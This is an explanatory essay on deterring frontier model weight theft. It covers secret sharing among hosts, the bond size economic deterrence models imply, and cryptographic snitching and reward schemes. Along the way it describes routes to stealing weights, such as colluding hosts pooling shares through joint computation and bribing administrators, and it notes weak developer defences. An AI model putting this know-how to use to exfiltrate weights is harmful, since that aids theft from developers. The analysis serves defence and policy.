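# How large a collateral bond would have to be to deter theft of frontier model weights

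## Splitting model weights among hosts, and what a bond would add

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds to an input. Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, tend to keep the weights secret and sell access instead, so customers can use a model without holding a copy. Often another company stores the weights and runs the model. In October 2026 Tom Duff Gordon, who heads OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a British parliamentary committee that OpenAI does not always control models when someone else makes them available, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

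A host is a company that stores or runs all or part of a model for its developer. A developer that gives one host the entire model must trust that host completely. It can reduce the risk by splitting the weights among several hosts with a technique called secret sharing, so that no single host holds anything usable, but enough hosts acting together could still reconstruct the weights. A collateral bond is one proposed deterrent. Each host locks up money or other assets in advance and forfeits them if someone proves that it colluded. Whether this could work depends largely on how large the bond has to be, which depends on what the weights cost to make, what they earn, and what a buyer (possibly a government) would pay for them.

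### Why a copy is nearly as good as the original

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. A thief who copies the file has an exact copy of the model and can run it without repeating the experiments or the months of computing that produced it.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, suggest how a stolen copy could affect prices. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, any company with servers can offer such a model to customers, and competition among these hosts, which range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialist firms, pushes prices toward the cost of computing. A thief who published a secret model would push its developer's prices down in the same way, but one who kept the copy private could use it without affecting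 them.

The copy falls short of the original in some respects. The thief does not get the developer's staff or the next version of the model, still needs enough chips to run it, and may have no lawful way to sell the results. These limits would matter to a commercial buyer, but much less to a government that wants the model for its own use.

Theft also has a cheaper alternative, distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. This requires only ordinary access to the stronger model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. But distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. So a buyer who can distil should pay no more for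 stolen weights than the full model's added value over a distilled one.

### Secret sharing with two hosts out of three

Cutting the model file into pieces and giving one to each host is a poor way to split it, because a host with a third of the weights can read that third. Secret sharing avoids this by giving each host a share, a piece of data that reveals nothing on its own. In the standard version, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, any k of the n hosts can rebuild the original from their shares, where k is called the threshold.

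Suppose a single weight has the value 42, and it is split among three hosts with a threshold of two. The arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 100 and wraps around, so 101 counts as 0 and −59 counts as 42. The developer picks a random number, here 71, and computes 42 + 71x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The results are 12, 83 and 53, and each host receives one of them. Geometrically, each host knows one point on a straight line that passes through 42 at x = 0.

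Two points determine a line, so hosts 1 and 2 can recover the weight, which is the line's value at x = 0. They double host 1's share and subtract host 2's, which gives 24 − 83 = −59, and adding 101 gives 42. Hosts 2 and 3 take three times 83 minus twice 53, which is 143, and subtracting 101 gives 42 again. Host 1 alone has only the number 12. If the weight were 0, the random number would have been 12; if the weight were 1, it would have been 11; and so on through all 101 possibilities, which are equally likely. More computing power would not help host 1, because its share contains no information about the weight.

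For a higher threshold k, the developer replaces the line with a curve that takes k points to determine. Real weights are fractions, so the developer first scales and rounds them to whole numbers on a much larger clock, then repeats the procedure for every weight with fresh random numbers. Each share is at least as large as the original file.

Hosts can also compute on their shares without joining them. Suppose the developer splits another weight, 10, using the random number 5, and one step of the model adds twice the first weight to the second. Each host does that sum on its own shares.

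| | True value | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 42 | 12 | 83 | 53 |
| Second weight | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Twice the first plus the second | 94 | 39 | 85 | 30 |

Host 1, for instance, computes 2 × 12 + 15 = 39. The bottom row holds shares of 94, the right answer. Whoever is entitled to the answer can combine two of these shares to get 78 − 85 = −7, which is 94 on the clock. Nobody has put the weights together at any point.

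Neural networks consist largely of weighted sums like this one, but the remaining steps are harder. Once the intermediate results are also in shares, the hosts have to multiply one shared number by another, and the shares of each product lie on a curve that takes 2k − 1 points to determine. At least 2k − 1 hosts must then take part and exchange messages to return to the original threshold. Comparisons, such as checking whether a number is positive, need further rounds of messages. This makes a large model far slower to run on shares than normally.

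It also limits the threshold, which affects the price of a theft. Under these simpler protocols, the threshold can be at most two with three hosts and three with five. Other protocols allow a threshold as high as the number of hosts, but they need heavier cryptography. A developer who wants tolerable speed may have to accept that a thief needs to win over only a bare majority of the hosts.

### Where the protection ends

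Any k hosts can together recover all the weights, but k − 1 hosts can learn nothing about them. In the example, one host only has to send another a single file. They can do this with copies, on machines the developer doesn't monitor, and without interrupting the service, so the developer may not find out for years, if ever.

Splitting the weights therefore protects them only if fewer than k hosts ever pool their shares, which is called the non-collusion assumption. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking Omertà* that cryptographic protocols often depend on assumptions of this kind, which can be hard to guarantee when participants stand to make money by colluding. The assumption has to hold even after a host's contract ends, because the host can keep a copy of its share and sell it then.

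Hosts may also be less independent than they look. Two of them might have the same owner, or answer to the same government, which could order both to hand over their shares of the weights. If they run the same software, one intruder might get into both. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. The attackers were after customers' passwords and access keys, and one of the platforms, Fireworks AI, said it had found no evidence of access to models. Wiz found no common vulnerability, and too little evidence to attribute all the intrusions to one group.

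### The parties to a bond

A bond adds a financial penalty for breaking the non-collusion assumption. The developer writes the terms, and each host locks up its bond before it receives a share. An escrow holder keeps the money. This could be a bank, or a blockchain contract that carries out the forfeiture automatically, which is known as slashing. A judge decides whether a host colluded. This could be a court, an arbitration panel or, in principle, a program that checks a cryptographic proof. The buyer signs nothing, but the buyer's offer determines how large the bond has to be. The theft price is the most that a buyer would pay all the colluding hosts together.

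Hosts forfeit their bonds only if there is proof, good enough to satisfy the judge, that those particular hosts colluded. Finding the weights on the internet is not enough, because they could have come from the developer's own copy. Even if the developer can rule that out, a leak from a 2-of-3 scheme shows only that at least two of the three hosts lost or sold their shares, and the third may be innocent. Kelkar and colleagues study one way to get the missing evidence, in which a colluder can submit a cryptographic proof against its partners.

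The terms also have to settle what happens to a host when thieves break in and take its share. If a host forfeits the bond only for deliberate collusion, one that sold its share can claim it was hacked, and someone has to show that it wasn't. If a host forfeits the bond for any loss of its share, that claim no longer helps it, and hosts have a reason to spend more on security. But an honest host could then lose its whole bond through bad luck, and it will charge the developer for that risk.

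Deterring a host and compensating a developer can require very different sums. If a buyer offers two hosts $100 million to divide equally, and exposure is certain, a bond of slightly over $50 million each would make the sale unprofitable for both, even if the developer would lose $2 billion from the theft. Together, those bonds would cover only about a twentieth of the developer's loss. Conversely, a state might value the weights at more than the developer would lose, and then a bond that covered the developer's full loss would still be too small to stop the sale. In practice exposure is far from certain, and the bond has to grow as the chance of attribution falls.

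A forfeited bond can deter theft no matter who receives the money, as long as the colluders do not get it back. Paying it to the developer also provides compensation for the theft, but gives the developer a financial interest in accusing its hosts. Destroying the money removes that interest but leaves the developer uncompensated.

Even without a bond, a host would lose its franchise value, meaning its future business, if it became known to have sold a client's model. That loss can be total. Zeabur, one of the platforms in Wiz's count, announced that it would shut down because of its incident, Infobae reported. For a large cloud company, the franchise value may well exceed any bond it would agree to post. A bond adds most where a host has little future business to lose or plans to leave the business. It also helps against a host that the developer could not easily sue, because a third party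 already holds the money when the collusion comes to light.

### How real the threat is

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their model weights, and on the companies' defences. He wrote that China could erase the American lead in AI with one click by stealing an advanced model's weights, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. However, Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, which broke the story.

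The best-known leaks came from people who had permission to hold the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model on request, and within about a week someone posted a copy for public download. In January 2024 an older model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak is known to have involved a buyer, but they are the nearest precedents for a host that passes on the weights it holds.

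Later reporting has mostly concerned the developers' own defences. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from a RAND report on securing model weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Protection at that level can deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers but may not stop an operation backed by a country such as China, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic's own admission is stronger evidence. Gupta reports that in an August risk report the company acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders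 or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level.

Spies and intruders have tried other routes into these companies. In April 2026 a contractor's access reportedly let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release, according to the newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Such access lets someone use a model, which is much less than having its weights. In October the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, afterwards called both commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" for AI companies, though he did not say a state was behind the OpenAI case, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

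Hosts did not pool secret shares in any of these incidents. The argument that they would do so rests on motive, and the evidence about weak defences partly undercuts it. A state that can steal the weights from the developer's own computers, which usually hold the whole model, has little reason to pay hosts for them. A bond deters theft by only one route, so it is worth its cost only if the developer has made the other routes at least as hard.

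The bond is still a proposal. Some blockchain-based AI networks take collateral from the companies that run models for them, but no developer or host is publicly known to have posted a bond against the pooling of weight shares.

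## How large a bond has to be in economic models of deterrence

No such bond is in use, so there is no market price to consult. Since the late 1960s, economists have studied the same problem in other settings, asking how large a fine has to be to deter a crime and why employers don't ask their staff for deposits. Their models give a minimum size for the bond, which depends on the theft price, the chance that someone proves the collusion, and how long the money stays locked.

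### Dividing the gain by the chance of punishment

The starting point is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it (the value they place on the outcome) than from using their time and money in other ways. Let Y be the gain from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the utility of a sum of money. The expected utility of the offence is

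p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

An offender who cares only about the average amount of money gained or lost expects to gain Y − pf, where Y is the proceeds of the offence, p is the probability of conviction and f is the penalty. The offence is profitable on average unless f is at least Y/p. If a theft brings in $100 million and one thief in four is convicted, the penalty has to be at least $400 million.

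A bond smaller than Y/p is enough to deter someone who dislikes risk, while someone who likes risk needs a larger one. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. In his model, this implies that offenders on balance like risk. A healthy company probably doesn't, but a company close to bankruptcy might, since its shareholders keep the winnings if the gamble succeeds and have little left to lose if it fails.

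Becker's model also implies that the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. Police and courts cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. This doesn't apply to hosts, because a bond costs money every year it stays locked, even if nobody colludes. A developer can therefore save a lot by improving the chance of catching colluders and requiring a smaller bond.

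### Bonds from people in positions of trust

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, modeled officials who could take bribes. According to the online notes *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), the government deters bribery by paying wages high enough that an official would not risk losing the job. It can recover the cost by charging officials a fee when they start. This fee works much like a bond because the official pays in advance and gets the money back only by staying honest.

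Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, give a version that is easy to follow step by step. A worker posts a bond b and earns a wage w. Cheating is worth 1 to the worker, and the employer detects it with probability p. A worker who is caught loses both the wage and the bond, and takes another job at the market wage r. Honest workers end up with w + b. Cheats can expect 1 + (1 − p)(w + b) + pr. Honesty pays if

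b ≥ 1/p − (w − r)

At the market wage, the last term is zero and the bond has to be at least 1/p times the gain from cheating, which is Becker's result again. If cheating is worth $1,000 and the employer catches one cheat in ten, the bond has to be at least $10,000. If the job pays $4,000 above the market wage, a bond of $6,000 is enough, because the worker also stands to lose the extra pay.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that legal liability deters people only up to the value of what they own. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Likewise, the threat of a $2 billion lawsuit deters a hosting company worth $50 million no more than a $50 million lawsuit would. A bond solves this problem because the money is locked up in advance, so the host can't spend it or pay it out to shareholders.

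A bond takes nothing from colluders who are never caught. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, points out that earlier writers treated wrongdoers who cannot pay and wrongdoers who are never caught as the same problem. For a bond they are different problems, and the only remedies for the second are a larger bond and better detection.

Requiring money in advance also excludes some firms that would have behaved well. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but is so unlikely to do so that the expected loss is only $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million in assets keeps out owners who would gladly have paid the $100,000. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) makes the same objection to minimum asset rules. If only a few giant companies can afford the bond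 for hosting weight shares, the developer also has fewer independent hosts to choose from, and the non-collusion assumption becomes less plausible.

### The formula

Suppose k hosts pool their shares and a buyer pays them V, the theft price. If there is a probability q that someone eventually proves the collusion, and the bonds are still locked at that point, the hosts expect to lose q × B, where B is the sum of their bonds. To deter them, B has to be at least V/q.

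Proof of a theft may arrive after the hosts have their bond back. Let m be the median attribution delay, the time by which half of the cases that are ever proved have been proved. The simplest assumption is that a constant fraction of the remaining cases is proved in each period. Half are then proved by time m, three quarters by 2m and seven eighths by 3m. By time T, the proportion proved is 1 − 2^(−T/m).

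The hosts would do best to sell as late as possible. The covered period is the hosting period plus the time afterwards when retained shares are still worth selling. Hosts that sell on its last day face the risk of forfeiture only during the tail lock-up, T, the time the bonds stay locked after that. Their chance of losing the bonds is therefore q × (1 − 2^(−T/m)), and

coalition bond = V / (q × (1 − 2^(−T/m)))

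The coalition bond is the sum of the bonds of the k hosts with the least at stake, because a sensible buyer approaches those hosts. A bond of exactly this size leaves the hosts indifferent, so the bond should be a little larger. The buyer pays the hosts at once and they forfeit their bonds later, but this delay matters little if the locked money earns interest and the hosts forfeit that too.

Suppose the theft price is $1 billion, the chance of attribution is even (q = 0.5), the tail lock-up equals the median delay (T = m), and any two of the three hosts can rebuild the weights from their shares. Half of thefts are eventually proved, and half of those are proved before the lock-up ends, so the hosts lose their bonds in a quarter of cases. The coalition bond is therefore $1 billion divided by 0.25, or $4 billion, so each of the two colluding hosts must have posted $2 billion. The third host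 has to post the same amount because the developer doesn't know which two might collude, so the total locked is $6 billion.

The result is very sensitive to the chance of attribution, as the table shows for the same case with other values of q.

| Chance of attribution (q) | Coalition bond | Each host's bond | Total locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 0.5 | $4 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
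| 0.25 | $8 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| 0.1 | $20 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |

Locking the money for longer helps less. With q at 0.5, doubling the tail lock-up to 2m cuts the coalition bond from $4 billion to about $2.7 billion, and even a permanent lock-up would only cut it to $2 billion. Records of how long comparable thefts took to discover give some idea of m, but q is much harder to estimate because nobody can count the thefts that were never discovered.

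The threshold k determines how many hosts share the coalition bond, but not its size. With equal bonds, each host posts 1/k of the coalition bond, and all n hosts together lock up n/k times the coalition bond.

| Scheme | Each host's bond | Total locked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| 3 of 5 | $1.33 billion | $6.67 billion |
| 5 of 9 | $0.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 3 of 3 | $1.33 billion | $4 billion |

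The first three schemes have the highest thresholds that the simpler protocols for computing on shares allow. With those protocols, adding hosts makes each bond smaller but the total larger, up to almost twice the coalition bond. Requiring every host's share reduces the total to the coalition bond but requires more demanding cryptography. A higher threshold probably also has the advantage of raising q, because more people have to keep the secret, but the formula leaves out this effect.

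Equal bonds give the most deterrence for a given total. Suppose three hosts post $1 billion, $1 billion and $10 billion. The buyer can approach the first two, who together risk only $2 billion. If each host posts $4 billion instead, the total is still $12 billion, but any pair risks $8 billion.

The formula also assumes that proof of collusion identifies every colluder. If it usually identified only one of two, the expected forfeit would halve and the bonds would have to double. And the formula assumes that the colluders trust one another. If they don't, a reward for informing on a partner may deter them more cheaply, though Gong (2025), in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion*, finds that such designs achieve much less against colluders who never betray each other.

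### The buyer's price and the developer's loss

In Becker's model, a penalty meant purely to deter has to exceed the offender's gain, while one meant to fit the crime equals the harm done. The size of a bond meant to deter theft should therefore depend on what a buyer would pay for the weights, not on the developer's loss.

The two amounts differ most when the buyer is a government. Suppose a state would pay $3 billion for a model and use it only inside its own agencies. The developer might lose few customers, so its loss would be perhaps $500 million. With q = 0.5 and T = m, the coalition bond is $12 billion, or 24 times the developer's loss.

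In the government case, the developer chooses how large a bond to require and ultimately pays for it through the hosts' fees, so it has little reason to spend more than the theft would cost it. If most of the harm would fall on the developer's country, a bond large enough to deter the theft is unlikely unless that country's government requires or subsidises it.

V is also uncertain. Training costs, revenue and governments' spending on comparable capabilities offer some evidence, and a buyer shouldn't pay more than the cost of getting an equally good model another way. If the hosts could sell copies to several buyers, V has to include the payments from all of them.

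### Large hosts may need no bond

The extra wage in the model by Dickens and colleagues has a counterpart here in franchise value. Let F be the combined franchise value of the colluding hosts. They lose it whenever the collusion comes to light, even after the bonds have been returned, so

coalition bond = (V − q × F) / (q × (1 − 2^(−T/m)))

If the two hosts in the worked case would each lose $500 million of future business, their combined franchise value F is $1 billion, and the coalition bond falls from $4 billion to $2 billion. Each dollar of franchise value replaces two dollars of bond. If each host would lose $1 billion, no bond is needed.

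Up to k − 1 hosts can have no valuable business at stake if each of the others has enough at stake on its own. For example, suppose two of the three hosts are large cloud companies that would each lose $2 billion, and the third is a start-up with nothing to lose. Any two hosts include at least one of the large companies, whose expected loss of $1 billion equals the theft price.

How much weight to put on franchise value depends on whether customers would leave a host caught stealing. Many would find it hard to leave a large cloud provider, and a host that sold its share on its own government's orders might lose little business at home. New and departing hosts have little franchise value to lose. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, found a similar limit in employment. Wages that rise with age give workers something to lose if they are dismissed,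 which the paper calls a trust fund, but this is not a perfect substitute for a bond posted at the start.

Dickens and colleagues observe the same division in everyday markets. Firms that rent out bicycles, cars or video cassettes take deposits, partly because they can't easily refuse a careless customer in future. Landlords often charge less than the market rent instead, so that tenants have a reason to behave well. Likewise, a developer could pay a host above the market rate for years and ask for a smaller bond.

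### A buyer who covers the forfeited bond

Hosts may not bear the loss themselves, because the buyer can add the expected forfeit to the price or promise to repay any bond that a host loses. Either way, the bond sets a minimum price for the theft. In the worked case, the hosts have $4 billion at risk and a one-in-four chance of forfeiting it, so they will refuse anything under $1 billion. A buyer willing to pay $1.5 billion can still get the weights.

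A promise of repayment costs a risk-neutral buyer the same on average as paying in advance, since the buyer pays the $4 billion in only a quarter of cases. But it takes the risk away from the hosts, so a developer shouldn't count on their dislike of risk to justify a smaller bond, at least when the likely buyer is a wealthy state. No host could enforce the promise in court, though a government that wants to recruit more hosts later has some reason to keep it, more than a criminal group does.

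Shavell's analysis of liability insurance describes a similar problem. If the insurer can't see how careful its customers are, insurance weakens their incentive to take care. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union prohibited liability insurance, apparently for this reason. A developer can forbid its hosts to insure against their own collusion, but it can't prevent a thief from secretly promising to reimburse them.

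### Bribing an employee instead of the firm

The bond belongs to the company, but the person who can copy a share may be a system administrator on an ordinary salary. A buyer who would have to pay two companies $1 billion might get the same files by paying one employee at each $20 million. The employees would lose their jobs and might go to prison, but they would not lose the bonds. Shavell argues more generally that criminal penalties, particularly prison, can deter people whose assets are too small for financial penalties to work.

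The bond can still help indirectly if its terms treat an employee's theft as the host's own. According to Shavell, such responsibility for someone else's conduct, known as vicarious liability, reduces risk to the extent that the responsible party has assets at stake and can control the person who does the harm. Suppose a host with a $2 billion bond faces a 1-in-200 chance each year of forfeiting it because of an employee. Controls that halve this chance save the host $5 million a year on average, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on them. For comparison, Dickens and colleagues report that the Bank of America used 20 people and about $1 million a year in the 1980s to monitor the 3,500 employees of its credit card division.

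This arrangement gives a host that discovers an employee's theft a reason to hide the evidence the developer needs, because the host can keep its bond by saying nothing. Returning a large part of the bond to any host that promptly reports a theft would reduce this problem, but a dishonest company could then collude in a theft, blame an employee, and recover that part of its bond.

At an ordinary company, staff taking bribes seems a more realistic danger than management deciding to sell the weights. The leak that Mistral blamed on a customer's employee was of this type. The formula therefore gives the bond that would deter the firm, but a buyer with access to the right two employees could bribe them for far less.

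### Forfeiture without fault

A host that forfeits its bond for any leak, even one caused by a hack, becomes an insurer. If it has a 1% chance each year of a leak that is traced to it, its expected loss on a $2 billion bond is $20 million a year. Together, three such hosts would therefore charge the developer at least $60 million a year to cover losses that may not be their fault.

Shavell compares the same two rules for accidents. Under strict liability, the party that causes the harm always pays, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. When that party's assets are limited, the negligence rule gives it a stronger incentive, because taking enough care means it doesn't pay at all, whereas under strict liability care only makes payment less likely. This suggests letting hosts keep their bonds if they followed an agreed set of security measures.

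The negligence rule works less well for weights than for accidents, because a host with excellent security can sell its share and then show the judge how good its security is. One compromise is to presume collusion and let the host keep its bond only if it can prove that an intruder took the share. That would also encourage hosts to keep good records, but an honest host would lose its whole bond if a careful intruder left no traces.

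Insurance doesn't remove the difficulty. An insurer would refuse to cover deliberate collusion, but if nobody can tell collusion from a hack, it would end up compensating colluders too, and forfeiting the bond would then deter nobody. Any insurance would have to leave a large part of the loss with the host, and only that part would deter collusion.

### Whether the cost has to grow with the value protected

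The formula is linear in V, so if the weights become ten times as valuable to a buyer, the bond has to be ten times as large. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2025) bases an argument against cryptocurrencies on a similar relationship. A blockchain has no police or courts behind it, so participants commit computing power or money to make attacks expensive. Because competition removes their profits, the system's payments to them equal the cost of what they commit. For the system to be safe, an attack also has to cost more than it brings in. The regular cost of security therefore has to be large compared with the one-time gain from an attack. In an earlier version, Budish (2023) called this prohibitively expensive and noted that the cost grows in proportion to the potential value of an attack.

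The threat of prison can deter many thieves at once without anyone setting money aside for each of them, but a bond scheme has to tie up money for every host. A single bond also can't protect several models as well as it protects one, because a host that holds shares of ten models can sell all ten but lose its bond only once.

There are good replies to this objection, at least for weights. One is that a colluding host can forfeit its entire bond, whereas an attacker who rents computing power to attack a blockchain pays only for the hours used. The yearly cost of the bond is only its net capital cost, which is the return investors require on the locked money minus what the money earns while locked. This is a small percentage of the sum at risk, so the cost still grows in proportion to V but is a much smaller fraction of it.

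Hosts also have names, addresses, contracts and customers, unlike the anonymous participants in a blockchain. The 2024 version of Budish's paper limits its claim to trust "in its pure form without implicit support from rule of law". A known company's bond only has to provide the deterrence that criminal law and franchise value don't. Fire insurance also costs more when the building is worth more, and owners still buy it. The rising cost of a bond would rule it out only if a model's value to thieves grew much faster than the revenue that pays for protecting it. That could happen with a model that a government wants for military use.

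### Why employers rarely ask for bonds

Explicit bonds were rare in American employment in the 1980s, although the simplest models imply that they should be common. Dickens and colleagues cite estimates that employee theft cost American businesses between $15 billion and $56 billion a year in that decade. Their model implies that employers should demand large bonds and spend nothing extra on monitoring staff, yet about 7% of private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983. Dickens, Katz and Lang (1986) had already concluded from employers' spending on monitoring that something must limit the size of bonds.

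They consider lack of cash an inadequate explanation for why employers don't require bonds, because most workers have some savings and employers don't ask even for those. Cash matters more for hosts, because the bonds in the worked case run to billions of dollars and the firms with the least franchise value are usually the ones that can't raise the money.

Another explanation is that workers fear a dishonest employer would accuse them in order to keep the bond. Paying forfeited bonds to a charity doesn't entirely solve this, because the employer could still threaten forfeiture unless the worker accepted lower pay or harder conditions. Dickens and colleagues ask whether readers would entrust them with $10,000 that they could only give away to charity, and expect that most would refuse. The same objection applies to destroying a host's forfeited bond. The developer gains nothing from the forfeiture,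 but if it can influence the judge, it can use the threat to demand a lower fee, so neither side should control the judge.

They suspect that fairness is the most important reason. Managers hesitate to impose punishments that seem disproportionate, and honest staff resent being treated as likely thieves. I expect this to matter less between companies, which routinely ask each other for guarantees.

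The law could be a bigger obstacle. American and English courts have traditionally refused to enforce a contract term that makes one side pay more than the loss its breach caused, because they regard it as a penalty. Penal bonds, which were due in full whatever the damage, were common in early English law until legislatures prohibited them. A bond for weight shares has to be several times the theft price, so it could easily exceed the developer's loss as well, especially if the buyer is a government. The UK Supreme Court relaxed the English rule in 2015, when it held that a term is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Preventing the theft of a frontier model would probably count as such an interest, but a court might still object to a bond 24 times the developer's loss. A blockchain contract can forfeit the bond without a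 court's permission, but the host can sue the developer afterwards to get the money back.

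## What cryptographers have proved about deposits and collusion

A reward for informing can let a smaller bond deter collusion as well as a larger one would, because it raises the chance that someone proves the collusion. Some cryptographers have designed shares that produce a proof when hosts pool them, and others have worked out how much to pay a colluder for submitting it. Each of their theorems depends on assumptions about who holds the proof, who pays the colluders and whether the colluders trust one another.

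### Shares that leave a proof behind

Signing each share before handing it out does not give the developer reliable evidence of collusion, as Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) explain in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*. If host 1 produced host 2's signed share, that would show host 2 had passed it on, but host 2 can strip off the signature and send only the number. The colluders can also feed their shares into a joint computation, like the one hosts use to run a model on shares, which outputs the secret without showing any host another's share. Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe the consequence for shared decryption keys in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*. Enough key holders acting together can sell a working key that reveals nothing about who sold it, so they can profit without risk.

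The remedy of Dziembowski and colleagues relies on hash functions, which scramble an input into a short string of fixed length. One machine can compute hashes very quickly, but several machines jointly hashing inputs that none of them may see are slower by orders of magnitude. The scheme stores the secret so that learning anything about it takes a massive number of hashes. Colluders who want the secret in a reasonable time therefore have to let one of them do the hashing alone, and the list of inputs to those hashes then serves as proof that another host colluded.

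In the model, every host may be dishonest, but no group of hosts that trust one another may reach the threshold k. The theorem has two parts:

- If colluders learn the secret with some probability, then with almost the same probability at least one of them can prove that another host took part.
- Even the developer and all the other hosts together cannot produce a proof against an honest host, except with negligible probability.

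The second part matters for bonds, because it removes the danger that a developer invents an accusation in order to collect the money.

Sharing the secret takes little computation. With 256-bit hashes, the hosts and the developer jointly compute 256 hashes if the scheme requires every share, and 2,304 if it has three hosts and a lower threshold. The main assumption is that colluders can jointly compute at most a constant fraction of the number of hashes that honest users compute to open the secret. Storing a secret for years gives colluders more time, so opening it has to take more work. Colluders who managed 1,000 joint hashes a second would compute about 32 billion in a year, which a modern graphics card computes in seconds. If a state ran thousands of joint computations at once, opening the secret would have to take proportionally more work, but that would probably still be feasible.

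The scheme doesn't specify how large the deposit should be. Dziembowski and colleagues leave incentives for later work, and only suggest that the informer could receive part of the other colluders' deposits. A follow-up by Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) keeps the guarantee even if the colluders can use a trusted third party, such as a blockchain contract, to rebuild the secret. It also removes the need for honest hosts to do the joint hashing.

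### A reward for the only host that reports

A proof of collusion has no effect if the colluder who holds it stays silent. *Breaking Omertà*, a 2025 paper by Kelkar and colleagues, assumes such a proof exists and analyzes what payments would make someone submit it. In its main design, any report makes every host forfeit its deposit, but the reporter collects the money only if no other report arrives. The reward is limited to a single report because reports are anonymous, and one host could otherwise send several.

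Suppose two hosts hold shares of the weights, both shares are needed to rebuild them, and a buyer pays each host $500 million. Each host has deposited $510 million. If only one host reports, it collects both deposits, or $1,020 million. The table shows what each host ends up with, in millions of dollars, including the buyer's payment.

| | Host 2 stays silent | Host 2 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Host 1 stays silent | 500 and 500 | −10 and 1,010 |
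| Host 1 reports | 1,010 and −10 | −10 and −10 |

Reporting never leaves a host worse off than staying silent, and it leaves the host $510 million better off if the other stays silent. So at least one host will report, and at least one will lose $10 million overall. That host would do better to refuse the buyer's offer at the start, so the sale never takes place. Kelkar and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of hosts, a deposit slightly larger than each colluder's gain is enough to deter collusion if at least one colluder holds a proof.

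Without a reward, the bond formula gave a bond of $2 billion per host for the same $1 billion theft, because the hosts had only a one-in-four chance of losing their bonds. The reward makes that loss certain, so the bond falls to about a quarter of that. The saving is smaller when detection is already good. If outside investigators would prove nine in ten thefts before the bonds were released, a reward would reduce the bond by only a tenth.

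A bigger reward can't push the deposit much lower. Suppose each host deposits only $300 million. If host 1 reports, host 2 loses its deposit but keeps the buyer's $500 million, for a gain of $200 million. Both hosts would therefore accept the buyer's offer even if they expected a report. Kelkar and colleagues call the deposit small, but the colluding hosts' deposits together still have to exceed what the buyer pays them.

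Deposits of this kind are cheaper to use in the setting where researchers first developed them. A client gives the same computation to two cloud companies and compares their answers, but the companies can cheat by agreeing on a made-up answer. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) describes a contract that pays the first company to report such a deal. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) studies a similar arrangement, in which a rational ringleader never offers a bribe larger than the cost of the computation it avoids. This keeps the possible gain from cheating low, whereas nothing comparable limits what a buyer might pay for model weights.

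The basic rule also penalizes innocent hosts. With three hosts and a threshold of two, the third host would forfeit $510 million for a theft it had no part in. Its deposit can't go into the reward, because two colluders could then report themselves and take it. In an example about cryptocurrency wallets, Kelkar and colleagues keep the reward just below the sum of the colluders' own deposits. A proof that identifies the colluders avoids the problem, and the snitching scheme identifies at least one.

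### Hosts that ignore money and hosts that act as one

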